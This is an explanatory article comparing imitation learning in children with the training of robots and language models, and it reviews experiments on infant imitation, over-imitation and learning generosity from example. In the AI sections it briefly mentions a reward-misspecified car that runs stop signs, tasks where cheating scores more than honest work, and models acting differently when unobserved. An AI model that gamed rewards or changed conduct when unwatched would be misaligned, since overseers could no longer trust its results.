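# Imitation-based learning in humans and artificial agents, and whether it can transmit good conduct

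## What imitation is, and what it would take to pass on good conduct

Imitation-based learning is learning to act by copying someone who already knows how. People do this all their lives, learning to hold chopsticks, queue for a bus or take their shoes off at a friend's door mostly by watching others. Engineers use the same idea to train robots, self-driving cars and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), which often start out by reproducing recorded human behaviour. Copying clearly passes on skills and habits, but it is less clear whether it passes on good conduct, meaning behaviour that suits the situation and stays reliable across situations, including when it requires sacrifice.

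A four-year-old girl is walking to the shop with her father. A man they don't know is sitting by the entrance with a paper cup in front of him. The father stops, crouches and drops a coin into the cup, and they go in. He explains nothing, and nobody praises her for watching.

She could have learned any of at least five different things. She may have picked up the movement of crouching and letting go of a coin over a cup. She may have noticed the result, that the man now has a coin. She may have worked out the goal, that he should be able to buy some food. She may have inferred a rule, that when someone sits outside a shop with a cup, she should give him a coin. Or she may have understood a reason for giving, that he is hungry and her family can spare the money.

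The next day, outside the same shop, all five lead the girl to put a coin in the man's cup. They lead to different actions only when the situation changes. A girl who has learned only the movement might drop a coin into somebody's coffee. A girl who has learned the goal might hand over her sandwich, even though her father gave a coin. The rule covers the next man with a cup but not the classmate who forgot her lunch, while the reason covers both. A child who guesses at goals can also guess wrong, and might decide that people give coins to strangers to hear them say thank you.

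Psychologists distinguish imitation from emulation. In *imitation*, the learner reproduces the actions of a demonstrator (the person or machine it copies), and not only the result. In *emulation*, the learner achieves the result by whatever means it finds. *Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens* calls the first process copying and the second product copying.

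Researchers disagree about how much of the demonstrator's purpose an emulator has to grasp. In *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues treat emulation as learning only about the results of what others do. In *Social learning in humans and other animals*, the emulator identifies the goal and then finds suitable actions, typically by trial and error. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* accommodates both views by distinguishing goal emulation, in which the observer attributes a goal to the demonstrator, from result emulation, in which it need not. The two are hard to tell apart by watching, since a girl who wants the man fed and a girl who wants a coin in the cup may do exactly the same thing.

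It isn't obvious which of these a learner should do, either. Carpenter and Call (2007), in *The question of ‘what to imitate’*, imagine a robot that watches a man push a lever with his foot. The robot should perhaps use its foot too. Now suppose the man's arms are broken. The foot was a makeshift, and a robot with working hands could sensibly push with those. Their view is that it is often more useful to adopt the demonstrator's goal, and to copy the actions only if they are intended and matter to the task. (Children don't always filter in this way. They will also copy actions that visibly do nothing to achieve the goal, a habit that psychologists call over-imitation.)

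The filter is harder to apply to conduct than to a lever. The father's crouch adds nothing to the value of the coin, so a learner who cares only about results would skip the crouch. But crouching brought the father level with the man, and that may have been the respectful part.

*Teaching by example* is letting a learner watch good conduct, without telling, explaining or rewarding anything. It covers both the father who would have given the coin anyway and the father who stops to give it because his daughter is there. The first case is common among animals as well as people. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* includes in social learning cases where the knowledgeable individual does nothing to make learning easier. A father who means to teach can also pick his moment and slow down, but if he sticks to example, he can't tell his daughter which of the five things he meant.

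### Telling, explaining and rewarding

He could just tell her, "When we pass someone who is begging, we give a coin." This is *instruction*, and it spares her from having to guess the rule. But the rule covers only the cases its wording describes, so it doesn't apply to the classmate without lunch, who isn't begging.

With *explained reasons*, he tells her that the man has had nothing to eat and that they have more than they need. She can apply these reasons to cases he never mentioned, if she understands them and cares. Adults and four-year-olds alike can understand an argument without acting on it.

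*Reward or punishment* works on what the child does herself. Her father praises her when she gives, or scolds her when she walks past. She has to do something before he can praise it, and she can't tell from the praise alone whether it was for giving, for being quick about it, or for doing what Daddy does.

Copying is appealing partly because it is efficient. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* observes that a child who copies can skip long trial and error and needs no direct instruction from a teacher. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* reports a similar argument that copying is faster than conditioning by caretakers and safer than letting the child find out alone. These advantages in speed and safety don't show whether what the child acquires will last.

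A popular argument for explaining the reasons behind good conduct appears in the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should act. The company chose to explain its thinking instead of only issuing directives, on the ground that values merely imposed by others "can crack under pressure", while values that someone has examined and endorsed are more robust. Anthropic presents this as likely, not as a finding. Experiments can test the claim in children and in AI models.

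Testing whether example alone can pass on good conduct takes some care, because families mix teaching methods within a single minute. A father who gives a coin, says why, and smiles when his daughter copies him has used example, reasons and reward together, so what she does next week is poor evidence for the effect of any one of them. An experimenter has to separate the methods, for instance by giving one group of learners the example alone and another group the example with a reason.

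### Three ways to train an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a program that observes its situation and picks an action using a rule that engineers call its *policy*. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to drive across a city as quickly as possible and can learn from an expert's routes.

In *behavioural cloning*, developers turn the expert's drives into a list of pairs, each made up of a situation *x* and the action *u* that the driver took in it. They then adjust the policy to predict the recorded actions, often by minimising the average of −log π(*u* | *x*), where π(*u* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to the driver's actual choice. If the driver turned right at a crossing, the car learns to turn right there. The procedure doesn't include a goal, which becomes a problem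 at crossings the driver never visited, and small mistakes can carry the car to more and more of them.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same recordings but tries to infer the driver's goals. The algorithm searches for a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation, under which the expert's driving scores best. Typically it adjusts its guess at the reward, trains a policy to score well on that guess, and repeats. The car may learn to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can apply that preference on streets that appear in no recording.

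Many reward functions fit the same driving. A reward function that scores everything zero fits any driving, because then no route beats any other. So the algorithms need an extra principle for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the one that assumes the least beyond what the recordings show. The girl's theory about thank-yous raises the same difficulty, since it also fits what she saw.

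*Reinforcement learning* needs no expert driver. Developers write the reward function themselves, for example minus one point for every minute on the road. The car tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. Formally, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Trying actions in a real city can be expensive or dangerous, and the reward function is easy to get wrong. If the car loses points only for time, it does best by running stop signs. Gammelli and colleagues cite the difficulty of writing a good reward as one reason to use demonstrations, since showing the behaviour can be easier than putting it into a formula.

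Behavioural cloning is the closest machine counterpart to imitation, and inverse reinforcement learning is the closest to goal emulation. The match is loose, partly because a robot may have a different body from the expert and be unable to make some of the expert's movements. A large neural network trained only to predict actions might also come to represent the goals behind them, if that helps it predict, so we can't tell what a learner has learned from the training method alone.

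### The stages of a language model's training

Language models go through several of these methods in sequence. The first stage is *pretraining*, in which developers train the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples. Anthropic's plain-language description compares the outcome to a sophisticated autocomplete. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes the aim more formally as making the model's probability distribution approximate the distribution that the data came from.

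Pretraining imitates many people rather than any one person. The text includes charity appeals and swindlers' pitches, and the model gets equal credit for predicting either. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a model that can simulate many characters. On this account, later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this account is right, the model learns to simulate both good and bad conduct in pretraining, and later training does much to determine which the Assistant shows.

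In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers choose the demonstrator. They collect prompts and the responses they want, written by people or by another model, and train the model to reproduce those responses. Amo Alonso and Pavone present the loss (the quantity that training reduces) as the same one used in pretraining, now applied to demonstrations. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) states that the procedure is behavioural cloning. It minimises −log π(*y*\* | *x*), where *x* is the prompt and *y*\* the expert's response. Because the model produces its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, this means predicting each next token of the expert's answer.

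*Reinforcement learning* usually comes last. The model writes its own responses and receives scores for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects human preferences and comes from a person or, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, from a small model trained to predict those preferences. With verifiable rewards, used for tasks such as mathematics and programming, the score depends on whether the answer is correct.

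Reinforcement learning depends on the imitation that came before it, but it isn't imitation itself, because nobody shows the model a response to copy. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source," meaning that training can't reinforce an attempt the model never makes. If earlier training left a model unable to admit failure honestly, rewards could not reinforce honest admissions.

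*Synthetic document training* fits less neatly into this sequence. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training Claude on machine-written documents about its constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. These resemble ordinary pretraining text rather than demonstrations of a conversation. The model still learns by predicting the words, as it does in imitation, but the words may contain a rule or an argument for it. Someone can memorize an essay on why people should give to strangers and still walk past a beggar. For language models, then, the training procedure should be distinguished from the content of the text. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations can use exactly the same procedure as training on documents full of reasons, even though the conversations show good conduct and the documents explain it.

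### Four tests of transmission

Suppose the girl gives the man a coin the next day. She passes the easiest test, *copying*, in which we put the learner back in the situation of the demonstration and see whether it behaves as the demonstrator did. The test should score the conduct rather than the exact movement, so that she would also pass if she gave him her sandwich. Passing is weak evidence that she has learned good conduct, since she may be giving only because her father is standing beside her.

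A test of *retention* checks whether she behaves the same way later, say a month on, when she is out with her grandmother and nobody has mentioned the man since. Machines need a different version of this test, because a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't fade over time but do change with every further round of training. The test for a model should check whether conduct it acquired in fine-tuning is still there after reinforcement learning.

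*Transfer* means showing the conduct in situations unlike those in which the learner picked it up. For the girl this might be the classmate without lunch, and for the car a crossing that the driver never visited. A language model that learned from chat transcripts may later operate software with no user to talk to. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that what counts as safe behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and that no training procedure can list all of these in advance. They conclude that engineers need to correct models while the models are running. For the same reason, anyone who hopes to train good conduct in beforehand needs it to transfer.

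Transfer also has to be selective. If an older boy demands the girl's lunch money and she hands it over, she has carried giving into a new situation, but not one where her father would want her to give. Measuring a learner's good conduct by how widely a behaviour spreads will therefore overstate it.

The hardest test is *resistance*, which is whether the learner keeps to the conduct when a bad example or a reward pulls the other way. The girl might be out with friends who laugh as they walk past the man, or her only coin might be the one she was saving for sweets. An AI model might face a user who keeps pressing it to drop its standards, or a task on which cheating scores more points than honest work. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is testing or observing it, and keep its character under role-play and persistent pressure.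 This is particularly difficult for a learner that only copies, because the same readiness to copy that led the girl to put a coin in the cup would just as easily lead her to laugh with her friends.

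## Experiments on how infants, children and apes copy

To study how children copy, psychologists have mainly made faces at babies and opened puzzle boxes in front of preschoolers. The puzzle-box experiments have given fairly consistent results, but psychologists still disagree about whether the youngest babies copy at all.

### Do newborns copy?

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies about two weeks old copied adults' facial gestures. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments. An adult kept a blank face for 90 seconds, to show what each baby did unprompted. The adult then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips, four times in 15 seconds, and gave the baby 20 seconds to respond. Six graduate students later watched videos of the babies without knowing which gesture the adult had made, and ranked the gestures by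 how likely the baby was to be copying each one. The finding was surprising because a baby can see an adult's tongue but can only feel its own. Copying at that age would mean that people are born with some way of matching the two, and several theories of social development came to depend on the finding.

Babies also stick out their tongues when nobody shows them how, so a test of imitation has to compare how often they do it after seeing the gesture and after seeing something else. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, made many more of these comparisons than anyone before them. They tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks old, though only 64 gave enough data to follow across all four ages. An experimenter showed each baby nine gestures (four with the face, two with the hands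 and three sounds), as well as a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening. The researchers could therefore compare babies' responses to each gesture with their responses to ten other displays.

The babies stuck out their tongues more at a tongue than at a spoon, a hand or a person making sounds. But over the whole study, they didn't do it reliably more at a tongue than at an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. The study tested nine gestures at four ages, giving 36 possible cases of imitation. In 14 of these, the babies made the gesture more when they saw it than when they saw at least one of the ten other displays, but they never made it more than they did for all ten. A researcher who had used only the open mouth for comparison would have reported that one-week-olds imitate, while one who had used only the happy face would have found no imitation at any age. Heyes (2016) concluded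 in *Imitation* that people learn to imitate rather than being born able to.

In *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) replied with eleven criticisms of the design and reanalysed the same data. Some of the criticisms are strong. Newborns can't make an "ee" sound, so their failure to copy one is no evidence about imitation. Some babies were drowsy, and all were shown eleven displays in a row, each for at most 30 seconds. The critics also thought it unreasonable to require that babies stick out their tongues more at the tongue display than at each other display separately, since a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would miss about two in ten. They instead compared responses to the tongue display with the average response to the ten others. At all four ages, the babies stuck out their tongues more at the tongue display, by between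 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations.

Because the average includes responses to a spoon and a pair of hands, a baby that sticks out its tongue at any lively face could appear to be imitating. The difference remains when the average includes only the six other moving faces, but three of those were people making sounds, and babies stuck out their tongues less at those. The reanalysis is decent evidence that seeing someone stick out their tongue prompts babies to do the same, but there is no positive result for the other eight gestures.

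*Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) pooled 336 effect sizes from 26 papers. On average, babies produced a gesture more after seeing it than in the comparison condition, by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96), which would usually count as a medium to large effect. But the results varied enormously between studies, and none of thirteen features of method explained the variation, including how long the adult performed, how the baby sat and whether it had already seen the experimenter's face. Which research group ran the study did explain it, with six of the sixteen groups consistently finding imitation. The least precise studies also tended to report the largest effects, a pattern that appears when small studies with null results go unpublished.

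Davis and colleagues consider two explanations for the positive average. Some laboratories may do something right that nobody has written down, or newborns may not imitate and the average may come from the freedom researchers have in scoring what a baby does. Several of these authors also ran the 2016 study, so neither side of the dispute is neutral. Davis and colleagues recommend, among other things, that rival groups run a joint experiment under an independent referee.

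Defenders of newborn imitation also object that most of the studies that found none tested babies who were already more than a week old (*Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*). The opposing view, that babies learn to match faces through experience, isn't fully supported either. In *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, four-month-olds played with a toy mirror every day for two weeks. Their brains then responded differently when they watched other babies' faces, but they didn't mimic those faces any more than before.

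It remains uncertain whether newborns copy someone sticking out their tongue and, if they do, whether this is related to the copying they do later. In *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), babies' early imitation scores did not predict their later social behaviour. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first appear at around six to eight months. Children undoubtedly copy others by the time they are old enough to learn manners.

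### The transparent puzzle box

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten devised an experiment to tell whether a learner is copying someone's actions or only pursuing the same result. *‘Over-imitation’*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 studies that followed from this experiment and describes the original. Three- and four-year-old children and young chimpanzees watched an experimenter take a treat out of a box using a series of actions, only some of which were necessary, and then had a turn themselves.

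Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, built a similar box for their study. The treat sits in a compartment behind a small door at the front. A hole in the top leads only to an empty chamber, which a clear barrier separates from the rest of the box. The demonstrator picks up a metal rod, taps the right side of the box, taps the left side, slides open the top door and taps the barrier. None of these actions helps to get the treat. Then the demonstrator slides open the front door and takes out the treat.

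Horner and Whiten used an opaque and a transparent version of their box. When the box was opaque, learners could not tell which actions mattered, and both children and chimpanzees tended to copy them all. When it was transparent, they could see that the rod at the top hit a barrier. The chimpanzees then left out the useless actions and went for the food, but the children still copied them.

The chimpanzees' behaviour is easy to explain, since they wanted the treat and could see how to get it. They evidently could copy the other actions, because they had done so when the box was opaque. They switched from imitation to emulation as soon as they could see that imitation was a waste of effort. A smaller number of later studies with apes have given similar results.

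The box experiment shows that these children and these chimpanzees handled the same demonstration differently, but the difference may lie partly in how they regarded the demonstrator. For a captive chimpanzee, a human demonstrator belongs to another species, while a child is watching an adult of its own kind whose approval may matter. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, argue that psychologists have overstated the divide between apes and children in several abilities, including imitation. They point out that most of the children come from Western countries and that an ape's upbringing affects its performance. For example, apes that grew up with a lot of human contact are better at following a pointing finger.

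### Why children copy actions that do nothing

Derek Lyons and colleagues proposed that children may copy useless actions because they misunderstand the box, automatically assuming that anything an adult does on purpose helps. To test this, they had an adult perform useless actions on a second container next to the one with the prize. Five-year-olds copied these actions when a bridge joined the two containers. When the bridge was broken, so that nothing done to the second container could affect the prize, they performed the actions no more than children do unprompted. This difference is hard to explain if children copy purely to please someone. Children also leave out actions that look accidental.

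But mistaken belief can't fully explain why children copy useless actions. In other experiments that Hoehl and colleagues review, children copied useless actions that came after the goal had been reached. In one study of five- to eight-year-olds, those who copied an action were more likely than the others to call it "silly" afterwards. When another team asked five-year-olds why they were going to do the useless part, many said they didn't know, although they could explain the useful part.

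A second possible explanation is that children *copy first and refine later*, which doesn't require any false belief. Most deliberate actions serve a purpose, so a child can save effort by copying all of them and dropping the useless ones as she learns more. If this is right, children who already understand a task should copy less, and they do. Five-year-olds who had explored a box for themselves were less likely to pick up useless actions from a later demonstration than children who had first watched a puppet solve it. The explanation accounts less well for why some children who have just seen a quick method still choose the longer one.

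Some children seem to copy useless actions because they want to get on with the demonstrator. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank had two adults open a box, one with useless actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the child the box. Children opened it the way the remaining adult had. They had seen the same two demonstrations in either case, so the difference must have come from which adult was present.

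Children may instead take the demonstration as a rule about how the task should be done. Unlike a wish to be liked, a rule applies to other people too and still holds after the demonstrator has gone. In one study, children kept using a slow method they had been shown even though it made them repeatedly lose races against an orangutan puppet. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought everyone, including the puppet, ought to do it that way. A rule would also explain copying after the goal has been reached. It doesn't explain the broken-bridge result, since a rule about tapping a container should apply whether or not a bridge connects it to anything.

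Each account fits some experiments but not others, and Hoehl and colleagues conclude that children copy for several reasons, whose relative importance depends on the situation. These motives would have different consequences outside the laboratory. A child who taps the box because she thinks it helps should stop once she learns that it doesn't. A child who taps to please an adult should stop when the adult leaves. A child who believes that this is how people do it might continue for years and correct other children who do it differently.

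### Copying a helper and a wrongdoer

A learner who copies everybody will also copy bad people. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Hanna Schleihauf and Stefanie Hoehl tested whether children are more selective. They expected children to copy in two ways. A child should quickly copy an action that looks as if it might work, such as pressing a button on a box, without asking what it is for. She should stop to think when an action plainly does nothing or when she sees two ways of doing the same thing, and only then should her feelings about the demonstrator affect what she copies.

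The 89 children were about five and a half years old. In the two experimental groups, each child sat colouring pictures with three women. One held up her picture and said how happy it made her, another tore it up and threw it away, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture. The victim then left, and the child stayed with the wrongdoer and the helper.

The child then saw a transparent box of golden marbles, which could be exchanged for stickers. One of the two women clapped, pushed a lever on the box back and forth, tapped a magnetic rod against her palm, pressed a button on the box with it and finally used the rod to lift out a marble. Only the last step was needed. She told the child to get a marble any way they liked, and both adults left the room. When they came back, the other woman lifted out a marble with the rod, without the other steps, and the child had a second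 turn alone. For some children the wrongdoer demonstrated the long way and the helper the short way, and for others it was the reverse. A third group had one turn with no demonstration and never saw the picture torn. The average number of useless actions per child, out of four, was as follows.

| Group | After the long way | After the short way |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer showed the long way, helper the short way (33 children) | 1.61 | 0.97 |
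| Helper showed the long way, wrongdoer the short way (28 children) | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| No demonstration (28 children, one turn) | 0.60 | |

On the first turn, children copied the wrongdoer. Of the 33 who watched her, 22 pressed the button, compared with 3 of the 28 who saw no demonstration. Only 4 of the 33 clapped, which fits the idea that children most readily copy actions that look as if they might work. Children copied the helper somewhat more than the wrongdoer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Groups of about 30 would often miss a difference of this size, so the result does not show that children copied the two equally.

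Learning the short way reduced copying in both groups. Children who had learned the long way from the helper still performed more useless actions than children who had seen no demonstration (p = 0.006). For those who had learned it from the wrongdoer, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.075). Schleihauf and Hoehl take this as a sign that the demonstrator's conduct begins to matter once children know there is a choice. The evidence for this is thin, because a direct comparison of the two groups on the second turn found no reliable difference (p = 0.63), and copying fell about equally steeply in both from the first turn to the second. Even if the effect is real, the design can't show whether the children were staying loyal to the helper or refusing to do things the wrongdoer's way.

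Other studies also suggest that a demonstrator's bad behaviour does little to stop children copying their methods. Children aged four to eight copied a member of their own group over an outsider, even when their group had behaved badly. In another study, Australian children in Brisbane and in the remote town of Borroloola copied useless actions about as often from an antisocial demonstrator as from a kind one. Yet children do notice wrongdoing. Three-year-olds are less willing to help an adult who has harmed somebody, and 16-month-olds choosing food followed the preferences of a kind or neutral character but ignored those of an antisocial one. A child could reasonably think that a nasty person can still know how a box works. The lever and button that the wrongdoer used in the marble experiment were also harmless, so the experiment did not test whether children would copy her in tearing up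 pictures.

### Other cultures, younger children and the home

Most children in these experiments come from Western cities, though some psychologists have called over-imitation a universal human trait. Berl and Hewlett took their box to the Aka, who hunt and gather in the rainforest of the Central African Republic, and the Ngandu, who farm nearby. A local man demonstrated for each group. Among those who got the treat, 60% of Aka children aged four to seven used none of the useless actions, compared with 15% of Ngandu children and 11% of Aka adults. In earlier studies in Britain, every child of about that age had used at least one.

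These samples are small (only 15 Aka children who saw the demonstration got the treat), and earlier studies of San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia found rates similar to those in Brisbane. But the Aka result deserves attention because Aka adults did over-imitate, so the habit isn't missing from their culture. Berl and Hewlett offer two possible reasons for the children's behaviour. The Aka prize equality and personal autonomy, so an Aka child may not feel a need to defer to an adult's way of doing something. Aka children also grow up among objects whose workings they can mostly see, while Western children use remote controls and touchscreens, whose workings are hidden, and so have good reason to copy an action before they understand it.

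Age also affects how much children copy. In *I wanna be like you* (2025), researchers in Montreal showed 73 infants of around 18 months how to open three boxes, with one useless action for each box. About 41% of the infants copied at least one useless action, but the infants as a group copied an average of only 16% of the useless actions and 89% of the useful ones. The researchers found no link between copying and the wish to belong, which they tried to measure with a test in which a woman and a robot on a screen each offered a toy. But the infants took toys from the robot as readily as from the woman, so the test may not have measured a wish to belong.

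The setting can also change what a demonstration teaches. Bach and Pauen (2026), in *Watch me*, gave 160 German four- and five-year-olds a transparent jar with a cookie in it, which they could open by unscrewing the lid. An adult first opened it with some useless actions added, using normative wording such as "this is how it should be done" for half the children and neutral wording for the rest. The normative wording led to more copying when a stranger demonstrated in the laboratory, but made no difference when the child's own caregiver demonstrated at home. The place and the person changed together, so either could be responsible. Perhaps children look for hints about what people expect when they are in an unfamiliar room, but already know how their caregiver does things at home. An effect of adding a rule to an example in the laboratory may therefore not carry over to families, where children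 do most of their early learning about conduct.

### From puzzle boxes to good conduct

With puzzle boxes, experimenters can distinguish copying an action from pursuing a goal, which they could not do by watching the girl outside the shop. A child who taps a barrier she can see through has certainly copied an action. The experimenter can also leave the room, as in the marble study, so that no adult is there to praise or disapprove. In these experiments, preschoolers often adopt a way of doing things after one or a few demonstrations, without a reason or any reward for the extra steps. Children probably learn many ordinary manners this way, including the parts that no parent could justify.

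Most of these experiments test copying within minutes of the demonstration, on the same box. They rarely test whether the copying lasts. Transfer would be undesirable, since a child who added the same useless actions to other tasks would have generalised the wrong lesson. Showing children a quicker method is a mild test of whether they will keep copying the unnecessary steps. In the marble study, over-imitation fell by about 40% after a single demonstration of the short way, which does not suggest a firm commitment. Pressing a useless button also takes a child only a few seconds, and skipping it makes nobody better or worse off.

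By about three, children also distinguish moral rules from arbitrary ones, such as the rules of a game. A child who treats "tap the box first" as a rule may be learning it the way she would learn which direction to deal cards, so her copying may be weak evidence of how she learns not to tear up someone's picture. To test whether children copy kindness, an experimenter has to let a child watch someone give something away, then hand her something she would rather keep and see whether she gives it away.

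## Experiments comparing example, instruction and reward in children

In the 1960s, psychologists began testing whether watching a generous adult made children more generous, and whether this worked better than telling them to give or praising them for giving. Typically, they let children win prizes in a game and then observed whether the children gave any to charity. The best-known experiment of the period tested aggression instead, and showed that children can learn bad conduct from example too.

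### Copying aggression

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested 72 children aged three to five at Stanford University's nursery school. A teacher and the experimenter first rated how aggressive each child was. The researchers then sorted the children into sets of three with similar ratings and randomly assigned one child from each set to each of three groups. The groups of 24 therefore started out about equally aggressive.

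Children in two of the groups sat in one corner of a room making potato prints while an adult played in the opposite corner for ten minutes. For one group, the adult quietly put together a construction toy. For the other, the adult gave up on the toy after about a minute and attacked a five-foot inflatable doll called Bobo. The adult sat on the doll, punched its nose, hit its head with a mallet and kicked it around the room, saying things like "Pow" and "Sock him in the nose." The remaining 24 children saw no adult.

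Children often punch inflatable dolls anyway, so the researchers had chosen odd actions and phrases that a child would be unlikely to invent. They also ran the test in a different room, away from the main nursery building, without the adult. On the way there, the experimenter let each child start playing with some attractive toys and then said she was saving them for other children, so every child arrived slightly frustrated. The child then had 20 minutes with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons, a tea set and other toys, while observers behind a one-way mirror noted what the child did in each five-second interval.

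Of the 24 children who had watched the attack, 22 reproduced some of the adult's unusual actions. About 70% of the children in the other two groups reproduced none of them. Roughly a third of those who had watched the attack also repeated the adult's harmless comments, such as "He sure is a tough fella," and no other child did. Nobody had told the children to watch, or rewarded them or the adult.

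The evidence that the example made children more aggressive overall is weaker. Watching the attack made no difference to how often they simply punched the doll or played with the guns. Children who had watched it averaged 20.0 mallet blows at other objects, compared with 13.3 for children who had seen no adult, but the difference was not statistically significant. The example clearly taught them particular ways of attacking a doll. Since hitting an inflatable doll hurts nobody, the experiment can't show whether they would have hit a classmate.

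Girls who had watched a quiet adult averaged 0.5 mallet blows, against 13.1 for girls who had seen no adult. But children who had watched a quiet adult spent more than twice as long sitting without touching any toys as those who had watched the attack. Bandura and colleagues concluded that watching a subdued adult generally narrows what children do. A child who hits nothing because she is sitting still hasn't necessarily learned to be gentle.

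One child said of a woman who attacked the doll, "That's not the way for a lady to behave." Another called a man who did so "a good fighter like Daddy." Boys copied physical attacks more than girls did, particularly when the attacker was a man. Children apparently judged whether the behaviour suited the person, by a standard that had little to do with whether hitting was wrong.

Bad conduct may not be especially easy to pass on. In *A Developmental Examination of the Modeling of Aggression and Altruism* (Fawaz, 1976), 64 preschoolers and fourth graders watched adults behave aggressively, generously or both, and copied the generous behaviour more than the aggressive behaviour. Children in the marble experiment copied a wrongdoer's harmless way of opening a box, and those in the Bobo doll experiment copied aggression itself, at least towards a toy. The value of teaching by example therefore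 depends heavily on whom children observe.

### When an adult's words and deeds conflict

In *Elicitation of Charitable Behavior in Children*, Rosenhan and White (1966) had fourth and fifth graders play a miniature bowling game in which they won gift certificates. An adult played too, and gave certificates to charity while the child watched. When the children later played alone, 57 of the 120 who had seen the adult give also gave. None of the ten children who had seen no adult gave anything. Ten is a very small comparison group, but if example made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about once in 400 experiments.

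Most parents talk about generosity, whether or not they also practise it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Bryan, 1968) separated the two in an experiment with 91 children. Each child watched an adult who either gave gift certificates to the needy or refused to. The same adult urged charity, argued for greed or talked about something neutral, making six combinations of words and deeds. The experimenter then left the child alone with certificates won in a bowling game.

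The adult's actions affected how many children gave, but the adult's words did not. An adult who urged charity but kept the certificates was therefore about as poor an influence as one who kept them without comment. The generous example didn't significantly change the total amount donated, so it seems to have worked mainly by getting more children to give. With only about 15 children for each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of words. But in further experiments of this kind, which Bryan and Nancy Walbek published in 1970, children's giving again followed what the adult did, not what the adult urged.

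An earlier experiment found the opposite. *Preaching and Practicing* (Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes, 1967) studied how well children thought they had to do before rewarding themselves with a prize. An adult taught each child either a strict or a lenient standard, and personally followed either a strict or a lenient one. Both the teaching and the example had powerful effects, but the effect of the teaching was clearly stronger.

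The two results may differ because the adults said different kinds of things. In the 1967 experiment, the adult instructed the child by giving a standard to use in the game they were about to play. Bryan's adults *exhorted* the child, urging charity in general, and a child could agree with this and still keep the certificates. The tasks also involved different sacrifices. Taking fewer prizes for a poor score meant following the rules of a game, while donating meant giving up prizes already won to benefit somebody else.

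In the 1967 experiment, the adult's instruction had some effect, but the adult's behaviour could undermine it. Children kept to the strict standard best when the adult both taught it and followed it. They broke standards most, even lenient ones, when the adult had held them to a strict standard but followed a lenient one. They broke the lenient standard least when the adult had allowed it for them but followed a strict one. A child may resent an adult who takes more prizes than the child is allowed, and Rosenhan and colleagues suggest that this difference in rewards contributed to the rule-breaking.

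These experiments tested children on the same day, and words might take longer to have an effect. J. Philippe Rushton's 1975 experiment, which Ben-Ner, List and colleagues (2015) describe in *Learned Generosity?*, included a second test eight weeks later, in a changed setting. Rushton had 140 children aged 7 to 11 meet an adult whom the school introduced as a possible future teacher. The adult behaved generously or selfishly and also preached to the children, who then decided how much to donate to the needy. The adult's behaviour strongly affected giving in both tests, while preaching affected it only in the second.

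The first test in Rushton's 1975 experiment suggested that preaching did nothing, but an effect appeared eight weeks later. This supports a less sweeping view than Rushton's later conclusion, drawn from further research, that children learn generosity by observing what a person does and not by listening. One guess about the delay is that children who have just watched somebody give or refuse to give have little use for a general statement about giving. Eight weeks later, they may remember the action less vividly and find the statement easier to apply to a new situation.

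Children also expect other children to follow a parent's actions more than the parent's words. According to McGill University's *Experts* (2026), researchers told 127 children aged 5 to 12 stories about parents whose words and actions on honesty either matched or conflicted. When they conflicted, the children relied more on the parent's actions to predict what another child would do, and they thought worse of inconsistent parents. The university presents the study as confirming that a parent's behaviour matters more than their words, but the researchers didn't test whether the children themselves told lies, and children can correctly predict that hypocrisy is a bad influence without having been influenced by it.

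### Exhortation and explained reasons

In most of these experiments, the adults urged children to be generous but said little about why. They were like a father in the shop example who says that one ought to give, rather than one who says that the man has had nothing to eat. Eisenberg and Geisheker (1979) tested whether this difference matters in *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*.

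In their first two studies, 278 third and fourth graders heard an adult talk about sharing. Some heard an appeal to empathy, which focused on how the recipients feel. Others heard an appeal to norms, which stressed that people ought to share, or a neutral message. The children could then donate part of their earnings anonymously. The appeal to empathy made them significantly more generous, whether the speaker was their own principal, a possible future teacher or a stranger.

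The result suggests that Bryan's exhortations may have failed because of their content, not because children ignore words. An appeal to empathy gives the child a fact about someone else's situation, which is a reason to give if she cares about that person, whereas a general statement that sharing is good repeats what she has already heard.

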